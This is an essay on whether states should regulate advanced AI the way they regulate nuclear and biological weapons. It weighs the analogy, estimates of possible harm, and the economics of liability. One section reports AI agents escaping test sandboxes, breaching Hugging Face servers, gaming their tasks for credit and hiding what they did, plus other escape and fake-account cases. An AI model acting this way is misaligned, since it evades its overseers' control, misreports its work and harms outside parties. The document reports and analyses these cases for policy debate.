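# The case for regulating advanced AI internationally, as nuclear and biological weapons are

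## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to prove

Some scientists, company heads and officials argue that states should place advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under strict international rules, much as they do with nuclear and biological weapons, before it causes serious harm. Advanced AI means the most capable general AI systems that exist now and the more capable ones that developers are trying to build. The term also covers superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The argument usually relies on the nuclear comparison, the claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons in ways that matter for how to govern it.

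Most of the rules under discussion are ex ante regulation, meaning licences, limits and bans that bind a developer before an activity starts. The other familiar tool is ex post liability, under which people are free to act but must pay, or are punished, once harm has happened.

The comparison often refers to two weapons treaties and one agency. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear material and facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Nuclear technology, biology and AI are all dual use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. AI is also a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy, like electricity.

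### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and list that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over 300 people signed it (Fortune, 2023), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

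The sentence commits its signatories only to ranking the risk from AI among the world's priorities, which is less than its reputation suggests. They do not claim that AI works like a bomb, give a probability, or ask for a treaty or agency. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day, went further. In it, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for "the same level of effort".

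Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had made the comparison years earlier. On 3 August 2014, he posted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk*). He dropped the "potentially" when he spoke at the South by Southwest festival in Austin on 11 March 2018 (Lepitak 2018, *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*). On policy, he argued that nobody would suggest letting the world build nuclear warheads as it pleased, a remark Business Insider later quoted. He was warning about superintelligence. He told the audience that narrow AI, which does one sort of task, would eliminate jobs and improve weaponry but was "not a species-level risk" (Syrmopoulos, *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*).

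Altman has referred more to the institutions that govern nuclear technology than to the bomb itself. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. OpenAI proposed a similar agency the same year. Amodei is less closely tied to the comparison. He signed the 2023 sentence, and in September 2026 he proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, but a person can favour such a slowdown without thinking that AI is much like a weapon.

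António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has made the comparison several times, though not always as headlines suggest. After he spoke to the press on 12 June 2023, *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) reported the warning as his own. In the transcript, published by the United Nations as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he attributed the comparison with nuclear war to "scientists and experts" and added, "We must take those warnings seriously." He said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised as knowledge-based and as having some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He also doubted that fixed rules could keep up with such a fast-moving field.

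By September 2025 the UN Secretary-General was himself citing nuclear arms control as a precedent for AI. He told the Security Council that states had met the challenge of destabilising technologies, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing on rules and building institutions (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). A year later he told the General Assembly that Cold War rivals had set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings and prevent catastrophe, and that AI demanded the same urgency (ITWeb, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*).

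### Three claims under one comparison

These people use the comparison to make three different claims, about scale, rivalry and control. Musk and the 2023 signatories claim that AI could do as much harm as nuclear war. In his September 2026 speech, Guterres claimed that the rivalry between the powers now competing over AI is roughly like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Altman in the Senate and Guterres before the Security Council claimed that the kind of rules and institutions states built for nuclear technology would also work for AI.

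Any one of three claims can be true while the others are false: that something could kill on an enormous scale, that rival states are racing to have it, and that international rules can control it. A natural pandemic can kill on an enormous scale, but no state is racing to have one. Aviation has international rules that work, although no air crash threatens humanity. Rival states competed over battleships before 1914, though battleships could not have ended civilisation.

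The shift from one claim to another is easy to miss because the two often appear together. Hendrycks went from the size of the danger to the success of nuclear cooperation, and Musk went from the danger of AI to the absurdity of letting anyone build warheads. But danger is no evidence that anyone can control a technology. The world's record with nuclear weapons is evidence about objects made of uranium and plutonium, and applying it to software requires a separate argument.

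### The argument from analogy

In its simplest form, the case is that states were right to put nuclear weapons under strict international rules, and should do the same with advanced AI because it shares many features with nuclear weapons. The strength of this argument depends on how many features the two share and, more importantly, on whether those features are the ones that justified the rules for nuclear weapons.

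In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero list ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share, including catastrophic risk, dual use and an advantage for great powers. They also list ten that only AI has. For example, it is general-purpose, decentralised and often openly available, private firms lead its development, and it has not yet caused mass deaths. By their count, firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They conclude that the differences matter more than the similarities.

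The count of ten against ten doesn't settle the question, and some of the entries are open to dispute. Klyman and Piliero hold that there are clear lines between peaceful and military nuclear work but no such line for AI. Röhrlich answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where the nuclear line lay, and that states set the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation. If she is right, the two technologies differ less in this respect than they seem to, but they still differ, because inspectors can at least measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

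A deeper problem with arguing from analogy is that AI can be compared to many things. Klyman and Piliero mention University of Cambridge researchers who have suggested 55 analogies. Anyone who argues for a treaty by comparing AI to the nuclear bomb has to explain why the bomb is the right model rather than, say, electricity. The only good answer is to name the features that make strict rules appropriate, and the case for a treaty then rests on those features rather than on the analogy.

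### What scholars do with the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works from the academic side of the debate. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nonproliferation", "arms control" and "IAEA". She then checked the reference lists of the works she found. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

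Hatz sorts the 43 into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control after the war. Several authors ask here whether secrecy among scientists helped.
- International security and strategy. One proposal in this group adapts nuclear deterrence: a state that made a bid to dominate through superintelligence would have to expect attacks on its AI infrastructure.
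- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and where most of the analyses also stress that model's limits.
- Safety regulation within a country, which borrows from the licensing of nuclear power plants. A developer might have to show in advance, for example, that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. It gives people a vocabulary for discussing strategic problems, including how AI competition differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The lesson of such a case may lie in how the two fields differ. Finally, the comparison makes ambitious proposals respectable, because serious people once put equally ambitious ones to Churchill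 and Roosevelt.

This is a fair reply to critics who think that listing differences makes the nuclear record worthless. It is weaker as a general defence of the comparison, because the selection criteria would have excluded most authors who argued only that the analogy misleads. The sample is also restricted to English, which matters when the question is what rival states might accept. None of the three uses is a reason for strict international rules, because a vocabulary, a warning and a wider range of options help people think about policy but don't determine which policy they should choose. The scholars in the sample are more cautious about rivalry than the politicians are. They tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon.

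### The argument from shared reasons

The other form of the case starts from the principle that a technology calls for strict international rules if it could do catastrophic, irreversible harm across borders and if states are able to control it. Proponents argue that advanced AI meets these conditions. Nuclear and biological weapons serve only as other examples of technologies that meet them, so people could make the same argument about AI if neither kind of weapon existed.

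Many objections to the analogy therefore don't, by themselves, weaken the argument from shared reasons. For example, private firms build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. That difference weakens the analogy, but it counts against the argument from shared reasons only if someone shows that private ownership makes the harm smaller, keeps it within one country or puts the technology beyond control. Another difference on Klyman and Piliero's list, that only AI can resemble human intelligence, might even strengthen the case for regulation. Biological weapons also show that the justification for strict rules doesn't depend on likeness to the bomb, since a pathogen has little in common with a warhead, yet states have treaties against both kinds of weapon.

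Other objections apply to the case for international regulation even without the comparison to nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero also observe that anyone can download many models just one generation behind the best, which bears directly on whether states can control the technology.

The argument from shared reasons is resilient but harder to establish, because it needs separate evidence that AI meets each condition. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are evidence only of what nuclear weapons do. A critic may also accept that AI meets every condition and still reject the principle, arguing that strict rules would sacrifice too many benefits. This is a serious objection when most of the economy uses the technology.

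The argument has four steps, and a failure means something different at each.

1. Advanced AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear or biological weapons. It might do so through uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools, or through loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer steer, limit or stop the system. If neither route leads to harm of that size, the case for treating AI like these weapons ends here.
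2. The rules have to come before the harm. This step rests on irreversibility: liability works badly where the injured are dead or no company could pay the damages. If it fails, courts and insurers can do the job.
3. The rules have to be international, because harm from a system built in one country could fall on others, or because a developer could move to wherever the law is laxest. Without this step there may still be a good case for strict national law.
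4. States can control the technology and check on one another. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, needs something to inspect. One candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Another is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model, and with an open-weight model anyone may download them. If states can control neither, the first three steps may all be sound and a treaty would still not help.

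## Whether advanced AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear or biological weapons

The argument starts with the claim that advanced AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons, but that scale covers very different amounts of harm. One bomb had killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima by the end of 1945, according to the city's estimate. A war between the United States and Russia could kill billions. No one can test the claim until someone puts a number on the harm.

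### How many people these weapons could kill

The highest published death estimates for nuclear war come from models of famine. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the sun and cause harvests to fail for years. They ran models of climate, crops and fisheries with several amounts of soot, then estimated how many people would have no food two years after the war. These estimates are less certain than those for blast and fire, because scientists disagree about how much soot would rise high enough. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that a small regional war would send up far less.

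No engineered virus is known to have caused a pandemic, so the death tolls cited for one come from exercises. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security staged Clade X, in which former American officials responded to a fictional engineered virus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, ran a similar exercise with the Munich Security Conference in 2021. The designers chose how deadly and contagious their viruses would be, so the death tolls show what specialists consider plausible enough to rehearse rather than what they predict will happen.

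| Event | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima, 1945 | About 140,000 | The city's estimate |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | 14.9 million | World Health Organization count of excess deaths |
| Influenza, 1918 to 1920 | About 50 million | Historical estimate, with a wide range |
| War with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons | 27 million at once, 255 million from hunger | Model by Xia and colleagues |
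| War with 4,400 larger weapons | 360 million at once, over 5 billion from hunger | Model by Xia and colleagues |
| Engineered virus | 150 million in Clade X, about 270 million in the 2021 exercise | Invented scenarios |

On these figures, an AI disaster would have to kill tens of millions of people to compare with a small nuclear war or the 1918 influenza, and hundreds of millions to compare with the worst cases. Fraud, lost jobs and hacked companies do far less harm than that. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* refers to extinction, which would be worse than even the largest war in the model, since that war leaves survivors.

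Most entries in the table are also forecasts. But the nuclear forecasts are based on weapons that exist in known numbers and whose effects physicists have measured, and nobody has a comparable basis for forecasting harm from AI.

### Misuse and the laboratory trial

If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, the pathogen would cause the deaths, so existing estimates of the harm from biological weapons would apply unchanged. Advocates of international regulation would need to show only that AI makes such an attack noticeably more likely. A small increase could matter. If, for illustration, an attack that kills 100 million people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, raising that chance by 40% would add 40,000 expected deaths a year. The true starting probability is unknown, so this calculation is only a reason to measure carefully how much AI increases the risk.

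The best public measurement comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without teaching on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, using a harmless virus.

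Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The LLM group usually did somewhat better on single tasks. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

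They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with LLMs lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to show that AI doesn't help. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper end of the interval is more informative than the failure to detect a difference, because it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But the team devised the analysis behind that interval after seeing how few people had finished.

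Two findings suggest why the effect was small. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required participants to choose DNA fragments, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Better models could avoid these errors, but it is less clear that they would be more helpful than YouTube, because much laboratory skill is manual and visual.

The trial also differs from a real attack, which would be harder in some ways and easier in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, each of which would stop many attackers. But an attacker might already be a trained biologist, and would now have newer models than the participants did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

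### What the developers' danger thresholds mean

No comparable trial with models from 2026 has appeared, and for those models the public depends mainly on the developers' own assessments. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treats CB-1 as reached. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that CB-2 had not yet been crossed, but wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

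That sentence and the laboratory trial are compatible because they are about different people. A beginner who can't keep cells alive gets little from expert advice, but a team with money, equipment and training might gain a lot, since it already has the manual skills and knows which answers to distrust. If AI mainly helps capable groups, there are fewer potential attackers than the usual picture of a lone amateur implies, and some of them are states.

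A company can also treat a threshold as reached before it has proof. Anthropic introduced stronger biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Participants in the Boston trial used unfiltered models, including Opus 4, and gained a modest benefit at most. Anthropic's caution may still have been right, because waiting for proof would mean adding safeguards too late. But the decision to treat a threshold as crossed depends partly on how much doubt a company will tolerate, so it can't be used to measure how many deaths a model could cause.

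OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserved that level for models that could open entirely new routes to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Thousands of casualties is about four orders of magnitude below the tens of millions in the smallest nuclear war in the table, so a Critical rating does not mean that a model is comparable with nuclear weapons. No known cyberattack has killed a thousand people. An attack on power, water and hospitals at once might kill many more, but any number for that is a forecast.

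### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

The other route needs no human attacker. The most commonly cited evidence is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability, and it meant to keep them cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both barriers. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises OpenAI's report and a separate investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. A single agent issued roughly a tenth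 of the assignments on their message board while it was active.

Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, according to Shivam, and began looking for ways to get credit without solving them. Some also hid what they had done.

The agents did real but limited damage. According to OpenAI's account, reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

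Other developers had similar incidents. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* lists three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models escaped test environments and one in which a Meta model breached another company's systems. It also describes a case from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people and then tried to hide what it had done. Outside the laboratories, an Australian man's agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full Pilates class, and cancelled another customer's place.

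In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 independent experts, and in September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system under three combined conditions: the system has a misaligned goal, it is able to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. In his view, all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

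On the panel's default reading, OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and the remedy is better security. On its graver reading, present training methods can produce agents that adopt goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. Passages of the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explain why the panel takes the graver reading seriously. Making a system more capable tends to help when it fails through ignorance or random error. But it can make things worse when the system is misaligned, meaning that its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what the user wants, because the system then pursues that goal more effectively.

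This is the strongest reason to think that small incidents today bear on large ones later, though it indicates only the direction of the risk and not its size. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel adds only that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could keep control of more capable ones.

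### The reply that these are engineering failures

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, draws the opposite lesson. He called the incidents "totally preventable" in an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes that should have contained them "were leaky and horribly designed". In remarks that Governance Intelligence reprints, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly said that people decided to switch off the safeguards.

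LeCun and the UN panel agree about the sandboxes but disagree about whether the agents were following instructions. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to cheat or to hide it, and hiding it is hard to describe as obedience. LeCun could answer that a system built to succeed at a hacking test, with its safeguards reduced, will predictably hack whatever stands between it and a good score. That is a fair description of what happened, but it is also close to what Bengio means by a misaligned goal, so part of the disagreement is about what to call the same behaviour.

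The remaining disagreement is about future systems. If properly engineered containment always works, more capable agents will only need better containment. But if agents can learn to understand their containment and plan around it, as the panel fears, today's good engineering might fail against the systems of 2030. The incident can't settle this because OpenAI's containment was poor, so the agents were never tested against good containment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between those who see a cybersecurity problem and those who see an alignment problem.

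LeCun's reply that accidents are preventable also doesn't show that there is nothing to fear, because a preventable accident can still be enormous. He also has to assume that people will prevent such accidents, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and several of its rivals did not.

His objection is stronger against the leap from hacking forty-one machines and four repositories to killing tens of millions of people. To do that, agents would have to gain control of things that keep people alive, or of something that kills them, and keep it while people tried to stop them. Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, a Bosnian survey of sceptics' views, cites LeCun's view that the real world is much more complicated than an AI laboratory. Other sceptics it cites argue that any catastrophe would still need a good deal of human participation.

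Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the gap is smaller. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that he said in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening in cyberspace and could easily happen in financial markets. A market crash caused by AI agents would be far worse than the July incident, but its scale would be that of a financial crisis, not of the wars and pandemics in the table. AI agents have been observed escaping human direction for days, but the claim that such an escape could kill millions is still a forecast, and nobody has explained how it would happen in enough detail to test.

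### How far experts disagree about catastrophe

Individuals differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. LeCun says he isn't worried "at all" about it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS News that there was no chance of AI ending humanity by 2030, Forbes BiH reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Huang and Hubinger disagree less than they appear to, because most of Hubinger's decade falls after 2030.

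Franzen is more afraid of people who would use AI to oppress and kill others, a grave harm that estimates of extinction risk would not measure.

Surveys are a better guide to researchers' views than quotations, because the people who speak to reporters tend to hold firm views. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more probable. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result suggests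 that many were guessing. Only about 15% of the researchers the team contacted took part.

Ezra Karger and colleagues compared AI directly with nuclear war in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). In a 2022 tournament, they asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to forecast catastrophes by 2100. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. That would be roughly 800 million people today, a toll near the top of the table above.

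| | Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 4% | About 2% |
| Median subject expert | 8% | 12% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause mass death, while the experts thought AI was more likely. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about six for AI, but only two for nuclear war. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, barely changed either group's views.

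Each group has a weakness. People who choose to study the dangers of AI probably thought them serious beforehand. Superforecasters have no track record of predicting events decades away, and they underestimated the pace of AI progress: they gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. The experts also did badly, giving it about 9%. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

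These percentages are judgements, not measured frequencies like a rate of car accidents, and they range from near zero to more than one in ten. In its preliminary report in July 2026, the UN panel reached the more modest conclusion that AI is advancing faster than scientific understanding, so nobody can guarantee that it will not cause catastrophic harm (covered by Le Poidevin for Reuters). That is hard to dispute, though one could say the same of several technologies that no treaty covers.

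The first step of the argument requires only that AI could do harm on this scale, and anyone who accepts even the superforecasters' 2% estimate accepts that it could. Those who put the chance at zero have not shown why so many informed people are wrong. The low estimates still matter when deciding how much to give up for protection, because rules that would be justified by a 12% risk might not be justified by a far smaller one.

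### Whether AI is more dangerous than a bomb

Some people think the comparison with nuclear weapons understates the danger. A warhead can't act on its own, copy itself or improve its own design. Physicists understand how it works and can calculate its power before they set it off, but nobody can do this for a new AI system. And a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would leave some survivors.

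Part of this describes systems that already exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no human directed the individual steps in the Hugging Face incident, and no bomb has done anything similar. AI systems are also easy to copy, since a model is a file of numbers, but running the copies takes computers. OpenAI started the 1,200 agents in July for its test, and they did not multiply by themselves. AI is still closer to a pathogen than to a bomb in this respect, although a virus needs only its victims to copy itself. States have a treaty against biological weapons even though pathogens can spread this way.

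The evidence for self-improvement is weaker. Developers use AI heavily in building new AI, but none has reported a system that improves itself without human direction. The prediction that such a system would soon surpass its developers may prove correct, but self-improvement can't yet be counted as a known difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

Nuclear designers could calculate the dangers of their work better than AI developers can, though people exaggerate the difference. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists worked out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a new AI model, because no theory links the way a developer trains it to everything it will be able to do. But nuclear designers also made mistakes. The American test Castle Bravo in 1954 yielded about 15 megatons,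 where its designers had expected about six, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The designers could still measure their error on a scale that everyone understood, and AI developers have no such scale for what a model can do.

Unpredictable AI may also turn out to be less dangerous than expected. Hong and colleagues planned their study on the assumption that LLMs would roughly double participants' success, and outside experts and superforecasters expected the same, but the LLM group did no better. If nobody can calculate what AI will do, estimates of its harm should range widely, from harmlessness to catastrophe.

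A nuclear explosion kills people directly, whereas an AI system has to act through laboratories, machines, networks or other people, any of which can fail or resist. Around 12,000 nuclear warheads exist today, and their owners could fire many of them within the hour. No current AI system can cause destruction on that scale so quickly. Musk was speaking of superintelligence when he called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and his claim is best read as being about a machine that developers are still trying to build.

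### Whether the harm would be slow instead of sudden

Other critics think that comparing AI to the bomb draws attention to the wrong kind of danger. In response to the 2023 statement, *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that AI is less like a nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, a disruption of global systems with complex and uncertain effects. The essay says that harm is already under way from disinformation that breeds distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake images and video that damage democratic debate.

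They are right that a search for one explosive event could miss damage that builds up. But nuclear winter is an odd choice if the aim is to calm the debate. In the model by Xia and colleagues, hunger after the largest war kills about fifteen times as many people as the weapons do directly. Nuclear winter also follows from a single identifiable event, a war, which diplomats can try to prevent, whereas polarisation has no such starting point and AI is only one of its causes.

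There is no agreed way to estimate how many deaths distrust and polarisation would cause. They might weaken a government as it handles a pandemic or a confrontation between nuclear powers, and so contribute to deaths on the scale shown in the table. It would be very hard to say afterwards how many of those deaths were due to AI. The CISAC account starts from trends that people can observe now, unlike the extinction scenarios, but its link to mass death is at least as speculative as theirs.

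The two accounts are compatible, since a country could suffer both years of gradual damage from AI and a sudden disaster. But they call for different remedies, because harm that builds up in public leaves time to study it, argue about it and change the law, while a sudden catastrophe may not.

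## Why rules before the harm, and not penalties after it

People can sell ladders or run warehouses without first proving them safe, because the prospect of paying for injuries should keep them careful. Anyone who wants licences or limits for advanced AI has to explain why that prospect would not make its developers careful enough.

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell compared liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

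### Who knows more about the danger

The best argument for liability is that it leaves decisions about safety to the developer, who knows most about the model. The developer has the training records, the internal test results and the people who built the model, while a regulator mostly has what the developer hands over.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell analyzed what happens when a regulator can't tell which firms are more dangerous. The regulator has to set one standard for all of them, and the best one suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous firms spend too little. Under liability, each firm can act on what it knows about its own risk.

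But a developer that knows more than the regulator can still know too little. OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended. *Certified Safe* (2024), which advocates requiring official approval for the most advanced models, argues that AI's possible harms are too unpredictable for liability to make developers bear the risk. That unpredictability also counts against requiring approval, since a regulator can't predict those harms either.

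Developers may also tend to underestimate the risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those who underestimate them most. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who overvalued the prize. In Shavell's model, a regulator can correct for this if it has a better idea than developers do of the general level of risk. A rule can also require developers to test their models and report the results, which reduces the regulator's disadvantage in information. Liability can discourage testing, because anyone who sues later can use the results as evidence that the developer knew of a danger.

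### Whether a developer could pay

Shavell's model shows why ability to pay matters even if no accident ever happens. Let *x* be the cost of a precaution, *p* the chance of an accident once the firm has taken it, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p* × *h* is as small as possible. A firm facing only liability minimises something else:

*x* + *p* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue after an accident and *y* is the firm's assets. Once the harm exceeds those assets, the firm has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

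Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage point. The expected saving to society is $10 billion (0.1% of $10 trillion), ten times the cost. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, so even if a disaster is certain to lead to a lawsuit, the precaution cuts the developer's expected liability by only $0.1 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines it.

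The break-even point is $1 trillion in assets. A company with $3 trillion to lose would buy the precaution because it would save $3 billion, but it would refuse one that cost $5 billion, even though society would gain from that one too.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion. Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon very likely could, but that many startups would go bankrupt. To his surprise, he concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, and that the race for market share mattered at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident.

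Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. That is one five-hundredth of the harm in the example, so the largest companies could pay for a terrible industrial accident and still fall far short of covering a catastrophe. His point about racing also supports the case for regulation, because a careful company doesn't lose ground to a careless one when the same rule binds every competitor.

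The model leaves out executives' desire not to die in a disaster that their own company caused. But executives have no more reason than anyone else to weigh eight billion other lives as heavily as their own, and one who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may see little point in holding back.

### Whether anyone would sue, and at what cost

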